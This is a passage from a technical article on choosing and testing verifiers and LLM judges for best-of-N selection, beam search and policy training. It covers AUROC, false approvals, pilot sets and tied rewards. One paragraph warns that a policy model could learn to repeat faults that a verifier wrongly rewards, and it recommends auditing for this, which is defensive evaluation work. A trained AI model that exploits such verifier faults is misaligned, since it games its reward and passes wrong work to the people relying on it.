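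Newer models' mistakes may also be harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found on three programming benchmarks that verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong solutions when a more capable model had written them. For verifiers that give numerical scores, the paper attributes this to the threshold for accepting a solution, so a threshold set for an old policy model may be too lenient for a new one.

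ProcessBench solutions average 7.1 steps and PRMBench solutions 13.4, whereas current reasoning models write far longer texts, in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Their first wrong step is therefore often harmless. Jia and colleagues assume in their main analysis that a solution stays wrong after its first error, and they treat self-correction only in an appendix. Anyone testing a current reasoning model has to decide whether the verifier should score the full reasoning or only the final written solution. The solutions in existing step-error benchmarks are much more like the final solution.

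### Cheaper checks

For best-of-N, a developer with three candidate verifiers can easily test all three directly on one set of solutions, so they don't need to know how well benchmark scores correlate with gains. For beam search and policy training, or when there are many candidates, some checks take less compute than direct testing and resemble the actual use more closely than ProcessBench F1 does. These checks require a pilot set of perhaps a few hundred problems with known answers, and several solutions to each problem from the developer's own policy model.

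Iyengar used pilots of this kind, with 8 to 64 solutions per problem, to choose policy models, sample sizes and verifier thresholds. On problems outside the pilot, the choices came within 0.8 points of the best available ones. The method predicted the accuracy of top-score selection no better than simple curve fitting did. But choosing between options only requires ranking them correctly, so an error that affects them all equally does not change the choice.

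AUROC is the standard measure of how well a verifier ranks solutions to the same problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. It should be calculated within each problem, because pooling problems also gives a verifier credit for recognising easy ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 with pooled tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

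AUROC is enough to predict best-of-2, but for larger N the top of the score range matters more. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are right, and two verifiers sort solutions into low, medium and high scores:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions: low / medium / high | 0% / 60% / 40% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| Wrong solutions: low / medium / high | 40% / 60% / 0% | 64% / 0% / 36% |
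| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-2 accuracy | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Best-of-8 accuracy | 91.6% | 73.5% |

Verifier A gives a high score only to right solutions, so its accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. Verifier B also gives a high score to 36% of wrong solutions, and its accuracy never exceeds 73.5%. Iyengar proves that the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of right solutions among those with the highest possible score. A developer should therefore also check how many of the top-scoring pilot solutions are right.

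**Scoring the policy model's own partial solutions.** For beam search, the developer can cut the pilot solutions off at the same step and have the policy model finish each one eight times. Among partial solutions to the same problem, a useful verifier gives higher scores to those that lead to correct answers more often. With 300 problems and four partial solutions to each, this test takes 9,600 completions, which can be reused for every verifier. Running ten searches with 16 candidates on each problem would generate roughly as much text as 48,000 solutions. The sample should include some partial solutions from a small trial search, because a search can favour odd text that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

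**Auditing false approvals.** Accepting wrong solutions usually lowers accuracy more than rejecting right ones. Suppose 30% of solutions are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If the system returns a random accepted solution, its accuracy cannot exceed 66%, however many solutions it samples. Halving the false approvals raises this limit to 79%, while accepting every right solution raises it only to 68%.

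For policy training, the developer should collect the wrong solutions with the highest scores and look for a common fault that the policy model could learn to repeat. Adding more judges is not a reliable substitute for this check, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

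The audit should also count ties, because the policy model learns nothing from a group of solutions with equal rewards. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested judges that gave either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. They measured the judges' accuracy on responses that policy models generated during training, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the reference. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The improvements were small, from 0.005 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

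Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues count the share of response pairs with the same reward. If six of eight responses receive 0.8 and the other two receive 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Ratings reduced this share in all eight combinations of judge, policy model and subject. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the verdicts would have scored better in an audit of accuracy alone.
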